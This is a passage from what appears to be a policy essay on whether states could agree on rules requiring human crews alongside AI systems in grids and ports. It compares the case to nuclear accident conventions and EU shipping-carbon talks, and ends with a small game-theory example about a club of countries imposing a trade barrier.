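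After a scare, states tend to agree on warnings before they agree on operations. After Chernobyl, they adopted conventions on warning and assistance eight years before the one on running reactors. After Fukushima, the United States and Russia resisted a stricter binding rule. At the current level of fear, the United States and China may therefore go no further than their alert channel.

An accident at a power station might also persuade only the country where it happened. Three Mile Island led the United States to set minimum crews without a treaty. If an AI dispatcher blacked out half of China, American officials might conclude that Chinese software was bad. If investigators blamed a tired operator, both governments could decide that they needed more automation. A shared staffing rule would be most likely to follow an accident that crossed borders and that a trained crew could clearly have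 stopped.

### A club of everyone else

Supporters of a smaller club would start with willing countries. They can argue that Europe doesn't have to wait for the United States or China, since exporters want access to the European market whatever their governments think. Zaritsky and Patrick treat the shipping talks as a test of whether other countries can defy the United States.

Some evidence suggests that other states can keep common rules going without the United States. Sixty-three states approved the shipping plan after the American walkout, and most of those that expressed a view in 2026 still wanted to build on it. The EU has charged ships for carbon through its own market since 2024 and has continued despite the American demand to stop. Its border charge has also influenced carbon policy in Turkey and perhaps China.

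The October vote is the main evidence against them. Greece and Cyprus abstained when the rest of the EU needed their votes, and Japan also abstained. The EU has promised to seek more flexibility for American companies under its border charge. A staffing club might also have less industry support. Many shipping companies supported the carbon plan because they wanted one rule for everyone, but port operators that have already paid for automation would have little reason to support a rule requiring crews.

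A club without the two racing states would also not cover the systems that cause the most worry about self-sufficient AI. It could still protect dockers' jobs in member countries and keep local crews able to run the grid. It might survive American opposition if it imposed only a modest trade barrier. In the ten-state example, a barrier of 1 leaves the racing state with 9, more than the 0 it would get if the club fell apart. The racing state would get 18 from a club with no barrier, so it would have reason to threaten members until they dropped the barrier and to leave their staffing rules alone.
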